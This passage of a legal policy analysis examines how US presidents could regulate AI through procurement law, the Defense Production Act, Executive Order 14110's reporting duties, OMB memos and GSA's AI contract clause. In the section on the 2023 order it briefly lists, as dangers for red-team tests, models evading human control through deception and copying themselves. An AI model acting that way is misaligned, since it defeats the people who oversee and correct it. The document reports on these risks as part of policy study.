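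| Ninth Circuit, *Nebraska v. Su* (2024) | Wage | Against: no working provision supports it | Arnold & Porter treated it as current law in March 2026 |
| Fifth Circuit, *Texas v. Trump* (2025) | Wage | For: the text is broad enough | Vacated March 2025 |

Presidents withdrew both orders before the Supreme Court had ruled on either. Early injunctions kept the vaccine mandate from taking full effect, but the wage rule applied to new contracts for about three years while the appeals courts disagreed about it. A contractor rule of doubtful legality can therefore change what companies do if no court blocks it at the start.

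### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court gave its fullest account of the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about limits on power plant emissions. As Nelson summarized the test, a court first asks whether the government has found a transformative new power in the vague wording of an old, rarely used statute, and then whether the action has vast economic and political significance. If both are true, the government must point to clear authorization from Congress.

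The wage order was upheld because it was not a transformative change. Obama and Trump had both set contractor wages under the Procurement Act, and presidents had also used the act for rules on discrimination, union notices and sick leave. An AI safety rule would have fewer precedents. A president would probably describe it as another condition on the quality of what the government buys, and challengers would say it uses a purchasing law to regulate a new industry.

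The size of an action is harder to judge because the Supreme Court has never set a minimum. The trial judge in the Nebraska case thought $1.7 billion a year was too little. He compared it with the emissions plan in *West Virginia*, which was projected to reduce economic output by $1 trillion, and a pandemic ban on evictions that involved about $50 billion. Nelson, writing only for himself, thought the wage order was large enough because it would cost contractors more than $18 billion over ten years. He also thought it politically significant that Biden had promised a $15 minimum wage for all workers and Congress had not passed one.

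Courts disagree about whether the major questions doctrine covers presidents. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits applied it to presidential orders in the vaccine cases. In *Mayes*, the Ninth Circuit treated it as a check on agency officials, who are less accountable to voters than a president is. Nelson replied that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person, so it should not matter which official a statute names. He pointed to the student debt relief that Biden had promised as a candidate and his Education Department carried out, which the Supreme Court struck down under the doctrine.

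Nelson accepted that the doctrine is weaker where a president already has constitutional power, as in many areas of foreign affairs. A president could therefore try presenting an AI rule as a matter of national security. That argument would do little for a rule based only on the Procurement Act, because Nelson thought a president's power over purchasing comes from that act.

Another dispute is whether the doctrine applies when the government acts as a buyer. Ramirez observed that courts had applied it to the government as a regulator, not as a buyer, and doubted that it covered a decision about whom to do business with. The Fifth Circuit had applied it to the vaccine mandate, but its judges acknowledged that the distinction might matter more if the government were really acting as a buyer. An AI clause would be easier to defend on this ground the closer it stays to the product an agency is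 purchasing.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* against Trump's use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. Trump had invoked the act against Canada, Mexico and China over fentanyl, among other uses. The law firm PilieroMazza wrote in *SCOTUS Limits Presidential Tariff Powers* that the decision narrows the executive's emergency economic powers and reinforces Congress's control over tariffs.

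The tariff case doesn't settle how far contract conditions can go, because it did not involve the Procurement Act and importers must pay tariffs whether or not they sell to the government. It is a more direct problem for a president who hopes to regulate AI developers under an emergency statute, because the Court did not accept that a declared threat and broad statutory language were enough.

### The government as a buyer

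Even if the Procurement Act is as broad as Ramirez thought, it may be unconstitutional under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to the executive without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Judge Allison Eid, dissenting in the *Bradford* case, argued that the act fails this requirement if it lets a president adopt nearly any policy in the name of economy and efficiency. The trial judge in the Nebraska case thought those two goals gave enough guidance. Ramirez sent the question back to the lower court, which never answered it because the case became moot.

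The government replies that it is only setting terms for its own purchases. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, "like private individuals and businesses," can decide whom it deals with and on what terms. A private company doesn't need a law to require its suppliers to pay decent wages, and suppliers that object can sell to somebody else.

Treating the government like any other buyer works well for ordinary terms in ordinary contracts, but extending that idea to every presidential rule raises two problems. First, the Supreme Court was describing the power of the government as a whole, and Congress has the primary power over federal spending, so a president who goes beyond the Procurement Act cannot claim to be exercising the buyer's rights on Congress's behalf. Second, the government has far more influence than a typical customer because, as Wiessner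 notes, some companies depend primarily on it for work.

*Bradford* shows how broadly the comparison can apply. The company ran trips for paying customers and held a permit to use federal land. Although the government wasn't buying the trips, the Tenth Circuit described the wage rule as a decision about the terms on which the government does business.

### Recent uses of the act

Contractor rules sometimes survive a change of president. Biden required agencies to use project labor agreements on federal construction contracts worth $35 million or more. These agreements with unions set pay and working conditions before hiring begins. Trump kept the order but told agencies to use the agreements when they are practical and cost-effective. Companies have successfully challenged dozens of individual agreements, but the Eleventh Circuit declined to strike down the whole rule, according to Bloomberg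 Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures*.

Trump's orders may produce the next test of the Procurement Act. *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities Challenged in Federal Lawsuit*, from the law firm Proskauer, reports that the groups challenging his March 2026 clause on diversity programs claim its False Claims Act terms lack a close nexus to efficient purchasing. Arnold & Porter thought challenges to the clause could deepen the disagreement among the appeals courts enough for the Supreme Court to step in. But the government could defend much of the clause under existing civil rights law, which would give judges less reason to decide what the Procurement Act allows.

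On November 20, 2026, Trump went further with the order *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), which again cites the Procurement Act. Contractors that receive a request from Congress must notify the White House and the contracting agency, and follow any instructions about what to withhold. Those that do not comply can lose their contracts or their eligibility for new ones, as K. Sophie Will reported in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (2026).

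Trump argues that the order promotes efficiency because agencies will share less with contractors if they fear that Congress will obtain the information, and contractors will then do worse work. That argument might satisfy the D.C. Circuit's lenient test. But the order also interferes with Congress's power to investigate, which raises a constitutional problem that a link to efficiency would not fix. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, told Will that the order was "clearly unconstitutional." An AI company with a federal contract would have to follow the same procedure if a congressional committee asked about the safety of its models.

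## The 2023 order that required AI developers to report

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110*, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies building the most capable AI models. A company can avoid contract conditions by turning down federal business, but this duty applied whether or not the company sold anything to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, before any court had ruled on it.

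Most of the 2023 AI order told federal agencies what to do, such as write testing guidelines and study the risks of biological weapons, but section 4.2 affected private companies directly. Biden opened the order by citing the Constitution and the laws in general terms, much as Truman had in 1948. In section 4.2, however, he named a statute, the Defense Production Act. He was therefore claiming authorization from Congress, which puts a president's power in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories. Whether he had that authorization depended on how broadly a 1950 law about industrial supply could be read.

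### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." Biden defined this as a model trained on broad data, usually without human labeling, that has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and can be used in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

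Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held each model's weights, the learned parameters that anyone would need to run a copy, and how the company guarded them;
- how each model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

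The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

The order did not require developers to run those early tests, so a company that had not looked for a danger had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not let Commerce stop a company from training or releasing a model that did badly, so the government would need some other power to act on what it learned about the most capable models.

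The order also required any company, organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power, even if they trained no models.

Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring those companies to report when a foreigner rented computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Trump later invoked the same law for his tariffs.

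### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes testing and judgment. Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions that would be easier to apply, and he supplied temporary ones. Under the temporary conditions, a developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

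A common way to estimate the computation used in training is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. If a model has one trillion parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is

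6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26

which is just over the threshold. With 800 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to report. Adding one trillion tokens to the smaller model's training data would put it over the line again. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts just the ones in use.

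The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the main threshold. These models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so the main threshold would probably not have covered them.

The temporary threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 percent of it the same work would take about 29 days.

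Computation is a convenient trigger for reporting because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous models over time. In October 2023 no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations, but the order also applied to companies planning to train one that would, which gave the government a chance to ask questions early.

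### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, with seven titles. In 1953 it renewed only three, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It let the other four expire, including the powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labor disputes. Truman's lawyers had found the requisition power too cumbersome to use on the steel mills in 1952. A president can no longer use the act to take over a company's property.

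Title I of the Defense Production Act covers priorities and allocations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War, it rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. To control a material in the civilian market, a president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without causing serious disruption and hardship.

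Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government uses loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to encourage companies to expand production. In October 2026, for example, Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for work under the act in fiscal year 2027. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. A president could use Title III to offer AI developers money for better security, but they could decline it.

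Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from "any person" as needed to administer or enforce the act. The section expressly authorizes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and the Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey manufacturers. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can face up to a year in prison.

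### Whether the power covers AI reports

The case for Biden's order begins with the wording of section 705, which is not limited to contractors, physical goods or particular industries. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure as well as military production. Biden tied the reports to national defense in section 4.2 of the order, writing that they would help ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI."

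When Commerce proposed a permanent rule in 2024, it gave a fuller defense. It said the military and its suppliers were starting to build these models into equipment and software, so the government needed to know how many companies could produce them, whether the models worked reliably, and whether foreign adversaries could steal or misuse them. On this view, asking how a developer protects its weights is much like asking how an aircraft supplier protects its factory.

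Critics considered the order a safety regulation in the form of a survey. Section 705 supports the rest of the act, which is mainly about getting enough goods and services for defense. Commerce's surveys are usually about supply. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations to find out what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's summary. The Pentagon learns little about whether it can buy enough AI from a test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon. Biden had also not identified a shortage of AI models. His order created a continuing duty for a small group of developers, whereas a typical survey ends once companies have answered.

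Opponents could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, since Congress passed the act decades before anyone trained such a model. They could have cited Judge Nelson's doubts, in his 2024 wage opinion, about reading the act's general wording too broadly. But Biden could rely on a more specific provision, and writing reports costs a company far less than changing its product.

Some of the reporting duties fit the statute better than others. The questions about computing clusters resemble an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. The questions about the security of model weights are also fairly easy to defend, because a stolen model could help an enemy. The red-team results are the hardest to connect to supply, especially for models that no agency planned to use. A court might have upheld the first two reporting duties and rejected the third.

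### The first reports, the proposed rule and the revocation

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report, including on their safety tests. The government did not publish the reports, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the companies disclosed or whether officials acted on the information.

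The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the industrial surveys and administers export controls. It tested its questions in a pilot survey, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Developers would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the speed threshold for clusters but raised the network requirement from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

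The bureau took public comments until October 11 but never issued a final rule. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. No developer had challenged the reporting duty in court, so the legal argument about section 705 remains unresolved.

A final rule would have been harder to undo. Trump could cancel Biden's instructions with a signature, but an agency that wants to repeal a regulation normally has to propose the change, take comments and explain its reasons. That process would have kept the duty in place for at least some months, unless the new administration chose not to enforce it. A president who wants an AI reporting rule to outlast a term would need to start early enough for the agency to finish it.

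Trump did not repeal the statute, which only Congress could do, and a later president could use section 705 to ask AI developers similar questions. That president would still have to defend the power in court if a company refused to answer.

### The threat to use the act against Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration considered using the same act much more forcefully. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Hegseth threatened to invoke the act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to such limits in its contract, but in January Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts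 allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Title I would let the government direct what a company did with its product, while Biden's requirements had only made developers report information. Republicans had called even those requirements "overreach."

The Pentagon already had access to Claude, and the dispute was about how it could use the model. The government's position would have been strongest if it had only wanted to be served before other customers, because agencies regularly use priority orders for that, including for software and computing services.

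A demand to drop the contract's restrictions would have been harder to judge. The government could argue that Claude would be the same model on different terms, and that Title I lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service, and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under Commerce's regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, but Commerce can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed Trump's order on state AI laws, thought neither side had "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favored the government.

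The Pentagon could have gone further and demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly in the act if it meant to require companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, read their power more broadly. The government could also point out that the act defines services to include developing critical technology.

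Rozenshtein compared forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the FBI's request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the Pentagon would have started with a stronger legal basis. Anthropic could also have argued under the First Amendment that decisions about how to train a model are editorial choices and that the government cannot force a company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

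Defying an order under Title I is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. He also thought the threat could work without a lawsuit, because a company that cannot predict the outcome may prefer to negotiate. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The Pentagon instead used procurement law to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court decided what Title I could compel.

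A president who wanted to make models safer would have similar difficulties with Title I. Its main purpose is to get the government things it needs, and a rule against releasing a dangerous model would do the opposite by keeping a product off the market. A president could instead try to use the allocation power to ration AI chips or data center capacity, as the government once rationed copper, and attach safety conditions. But according to Baker, the government has barely used that power since the Korean War, and a president would first have to make a credible finding that chips were scarce and essential to defense.

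### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, but it let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. In December 2025, it moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

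Congress kept the act from lapsing in September by extending it again, to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, the act is still in force, with six days left before the extension ends.

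A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The bill would also narrow Title I by letting a president use the priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under that version, Hegseth's threat would have required an emergency declaration.

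If the act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renews it, although work under existing ones can continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements with industry. The information-gathering power in section 705 is not among them, but that section lets a president collect information for two years after the act ceases to be in effect. A developer questioned during a lapse could argue that the general expiry date controls, and the government could point to the two extra years.

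## Rules for the government's own use and purchase of AI

The AI policies closest to Truman's 1948 order are instructions to federal agencies about their own use of AI. On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued such instructions in memo M-25-21. OMB had firmer legal support than Truman because Congress had told it, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, to give agencies guidance on AI.

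M-25-21 is strictest about "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. One example is a program that decides claims for federal benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, make sure people can step in, and offer a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the systems.

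Under M-25-21, agencies mostly check their own compliance. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the risks or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. OMB also collects compliance plans and yearly lists of AI uses. But the memo created no outside body like the Fahy Committee.

The instructions also have gaps. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. As of October 2026, no federal purchasing rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

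### The national security directive of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, he told them to adopt AI faster, bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, and make sure the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable." The Secretary of Defense must update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, and officials must review key guidance every year. The administration also promised that these agencies would never use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. The promise about surveillance adds little to existing law.

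Commanders, directors and agency heads answer to the President, through the chain of command, for carrying out the memorandum. The White House did not announce an outside reviewer. Truman also relied on the chain of command, and the Army stalled until the Fahy Committee examined its records. If officers alone report on whether their AI systems are controllable, a president may learn of problems late.

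One of Trump's instructions requires agencies to ensure that nobody without prior approval can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the armed forces rely on. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can normally change or withdraw it, so the agency would need a contract to prevent this. The developer might then need the government's permission to switch off a model, even if it had found a dangerous fault.

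Both sets of instructions replaced Biden's, which were less than two years old. M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memo but kept the chief AI officers and the impact assessments. Trump's June memorandum replaced one from October 2024.

### From the "unbiased AI" order to a contract clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It allows agencies to buy large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the models follow two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be a neutral tool that does not slant its answers toward ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

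Trump presented the order as a rule for purchasing. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order by itself puts no duty on developers, but Trump told agencies to write its principles into their LLM contracts. He also told them to make the vendor pay for shutting the system down if they end a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem.

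OMB explained how to do this in memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They were to ask vendors for documents such as a model's acceptable use policy and a description of its training and limits, so that buyers could judge whether the model met the principles.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, took the next step. Its largest program, the Multiple Award Schedule, works like a catalog of approved sellers and prices. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that GSA released a draft AI clause for the schedule on March 6, 2026, after the government had broken with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

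When GSA adds a clause to the catalog, it sends every seller a contract change. Sellers would have had 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their place in the catalog, according to the law firm Bradley (2026). For a company that accepted, the President's instruction would have become a contractual promise, which the government could enforce by ending the contract. GSA's contracting officers could not have left the clause out, because the President's order binds them directly.

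The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered much more than bias. It gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the company's "discretionary policies," although the company did not have to retrain the model. It also required contractors to use only American AI and banned foreign components. GSA based that requirement on another OMB memo, M-25-22, but Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that OMB had only made it policy to "maximize" the use of American AI.

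GSA at first gave companies two weeks to comment. It then extended the deadline to April 3 and held the clause back from that spring's catalog update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17 it published a second draft, which the law firm Crowell & Moring compared with the first in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

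| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted government uses | Any lawful purpose, with no refusals based on company policy | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order |
| Foreign components | Banned if a non-US entity made, developed or controls them | Contractor must "maximize" use of US-run models; incidental foreign components are allowed if they create no security or control risk |
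| Data | Government owns all inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on its data | Same training ban, but the contractor keeps its existing content |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, plus documents on how they work and how the company tests for bias | Documents still required, but not source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Termination over bias | Contractor pays reasonable shutdown costs, with no cap and no set chance to fix the problem | Contractor pays capped costs, and only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice |

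The June draft was tougher in some respects. The March version had asked for "commercial efforts" to follow the bias principles, while Crowell & Moring described the June version as requiring contractors to ensure that a model followed them. GSA also wrote separate terms for companies that develop, host, adapt or deliver a model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the main contractor had to pass these terms down the supply chain, including to developers with no government contract.

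### What industry objected to

The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association for companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected to most of the March draft. It warned in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that GSA had not defined "Artificial Intelligence capabilities," so the clause might cover a seller that only used ordinary office software with AI features. It also argued that the ban on foreign components would be nearly impossible to meet, because American developers employ people abroad and build on open-source software from many countries.

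The coalition's most important objection for AI safety concerned refusals. Developers build safeguards into their models so that they will not, for example, explain how to make weapons. The coalition argued that if GSA counted those safeguards as "discretionary policies," companies would have to remove them to sell to the government. GSA said that nobody had to retrain a model, but this did not resolve the objection because the coalition could not tell what a company was supposed to do instead. The coalition asked for an exception for legal, security and essential safety safeguards.

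The ownership terms could also have discouraged safety work. GSA wanted the government to have ownership and exclusive use of any improvement a company made specifically for the government. If a contractor found a way to make a model safer or more accurate while doing federal work, it could not have used that method in its commercial products.

The main contractor would also have been responsible for companies it did not control. Many sellers build products on another firm's model, and the coalition noted that model developers usually do not tell these sellers how their models work internally or how they test them.

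GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Contractors welcomed the narrower license in the June draft, but PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, considered it unworkable to pass duties down to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also unhappy with the June draft, particularly its treatment of open-source AI and the bias principles. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the draft.

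Companies disagreed about which firms the clause should cover. The software trade group BSA called the bias principles infeasible and asked GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop LLMs. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases its own models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," which would apply the clause mainly to companies that handle government information.

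GSA's main stated concern was protecting that information. It also worried that someone who gained control of a model could secretly change it in ways that affected government data or decisions, even if the contractor stayed the same. It had little room to compromise on bias, because the President had ordered agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who later criticized Trump's November order on congressional requests, thought the requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually."

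### The clause GSA adopted

GSA adopted a third version at the end of September 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled the catalog update containing the clause for November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

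The adopted clause is narrower than either draft. It applies when the government buys an LLM or a product in which one is an important feature, and when the model handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. The main contractor still has to pass the clause on, but only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for.

GSA also removed the list of bias principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to give factual answers that put accuracy and objectivity first. They must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was concerned that the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological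 content," since officials could apply that label to almost anything they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text still left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts had.

Some of the terms resemble safety rules. The government can run its own automated tests of a model's safety and truthfulness, and can stop using the model at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any significant change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, and within 72 hours any material violation of the clause.

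The financial penalty is small. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor owes at most 25 percent of the value of the affected order toward shutdown costs. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's access to their models for $1 per agency. A contractor could owe at most 25 cents on an order at that price. A company with larger federal sales would worry more about losing the contract than about these costs.

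### When purchasing rules need public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about contracts from its public comment requirement, but Congress passed a separate law for purchasing rules, now section 1707 of title 41 of the US Code. As GSA's *General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation Standardizing the Identification of Deviations* summarizes it, an agency must seek public comment if a rule relates to the spending of appropriated funds and either

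- has a significant effect beyond the agency's internal procedures, or
- has a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors.

Such a rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment. An agency can skip these steps temporarily if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make them impracticable, but it must take comments afterwards. An AI clause that makes sellers keep records, report changes and renegotiate with suppliers almost certainly needs public comment, while a memo that only tells an agency's staff how to organize their work does not.

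GSA adopted its clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its published regulations for a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA staff that a deviation stays in effect until the agency rescinds it or makes it part of the regulations, and that formal rulemaking with public comment would follow. GSA has not announced a date for the rulemaking.

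A company could sue, arguing that an agency must follow section 1707 even if it calls a rule a deviation. GSA would have a reasonable defense, because it published the June draft in the Federal Register, took comments for 47 days, and did not make the clause mandatory until 124 days after publication. GSA had also said in its notice that a deviation might follow. The company would have to argue that the final text differed too much from the draft, or that GSA needed to complete a formal rule first. The DEI clause for contractors is more vulnerable to a challenge because companies could not comment on it beforehand.

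A president can use a deviation to get a rule into contracts within months, but a later administration can withdraw the deviation with another memo, which it normally could not do with a formal rule.

### How much leverage federal sales provide

GSA's clause applies only to contracts that GSA awards, including the government-wide ones that other agencies order from. The Pentagon also deals with developers directly. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House. A president who wanted the same safety terms in every federal AI contract would have to instruct the Pentagon and other buyers separately, or have the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules adopt a common clause.

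Google sells its Gemini models to federal agencies itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered their products directly to agencies, but agencies can also get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service and Anthropic's through Amazon's. The cloud company or a reseller may then hold the contract.

Resale creates a gap in the clause GSA adopted. A cloud company might run a developer's model on its own servers and send the developer no government data. GSA defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data, so the developer could argue that it is not a subcontractor. The cloud company would have promised reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, even though the developer trained it. Tying duties to data handling makes sense for protecting government secrets, but a president concerned about dangerous models would need the clause to cover whoever trains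 them.

Federal sales are also a small part of the largest AI developers' business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to end the year with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be at most about 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue at that rate. OpenAI could lose its federal contracts and keep nearly all of its customers, whereas an aircraft maker that refused Roosevelt's nondiscrimination clause in 1941 would have lost the orders that were keeping its factories busy.

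The government has somewhat more leverage than its spending alone would indicate. Defense contractors may prefer a model that their federal customers also use, and developers value the government's approval when they sell to banks or hospitals. Private buyers can also adopt the government's purchasing terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that they follow GSA in combining notice of model changes with a chance to test the replacement, but warns that they would not have the government's bargaining power.

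A contract clause can influence training when a developer sells the government the same model as everyone else. Few developers would pay to train a separate frontier model for federal customers, so a training requirement could improve the version the public uses. But a developer can often satisfy a buyer more cheaply by changing the model's instructions, adding filters or fine-tuning a government edition. GSA's wording allows this because it calls for reasonable efforts and covers configuration as well as training.

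A president could write a stronger clause, such as one barring agencies from buying a model unless its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities, protected its weights from theft and let outside experts examine the test results. These conditions would have a good chance of passing the nexus test if they covered only the models that agencies buy. But a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it, and such a clause would not apply during that time.

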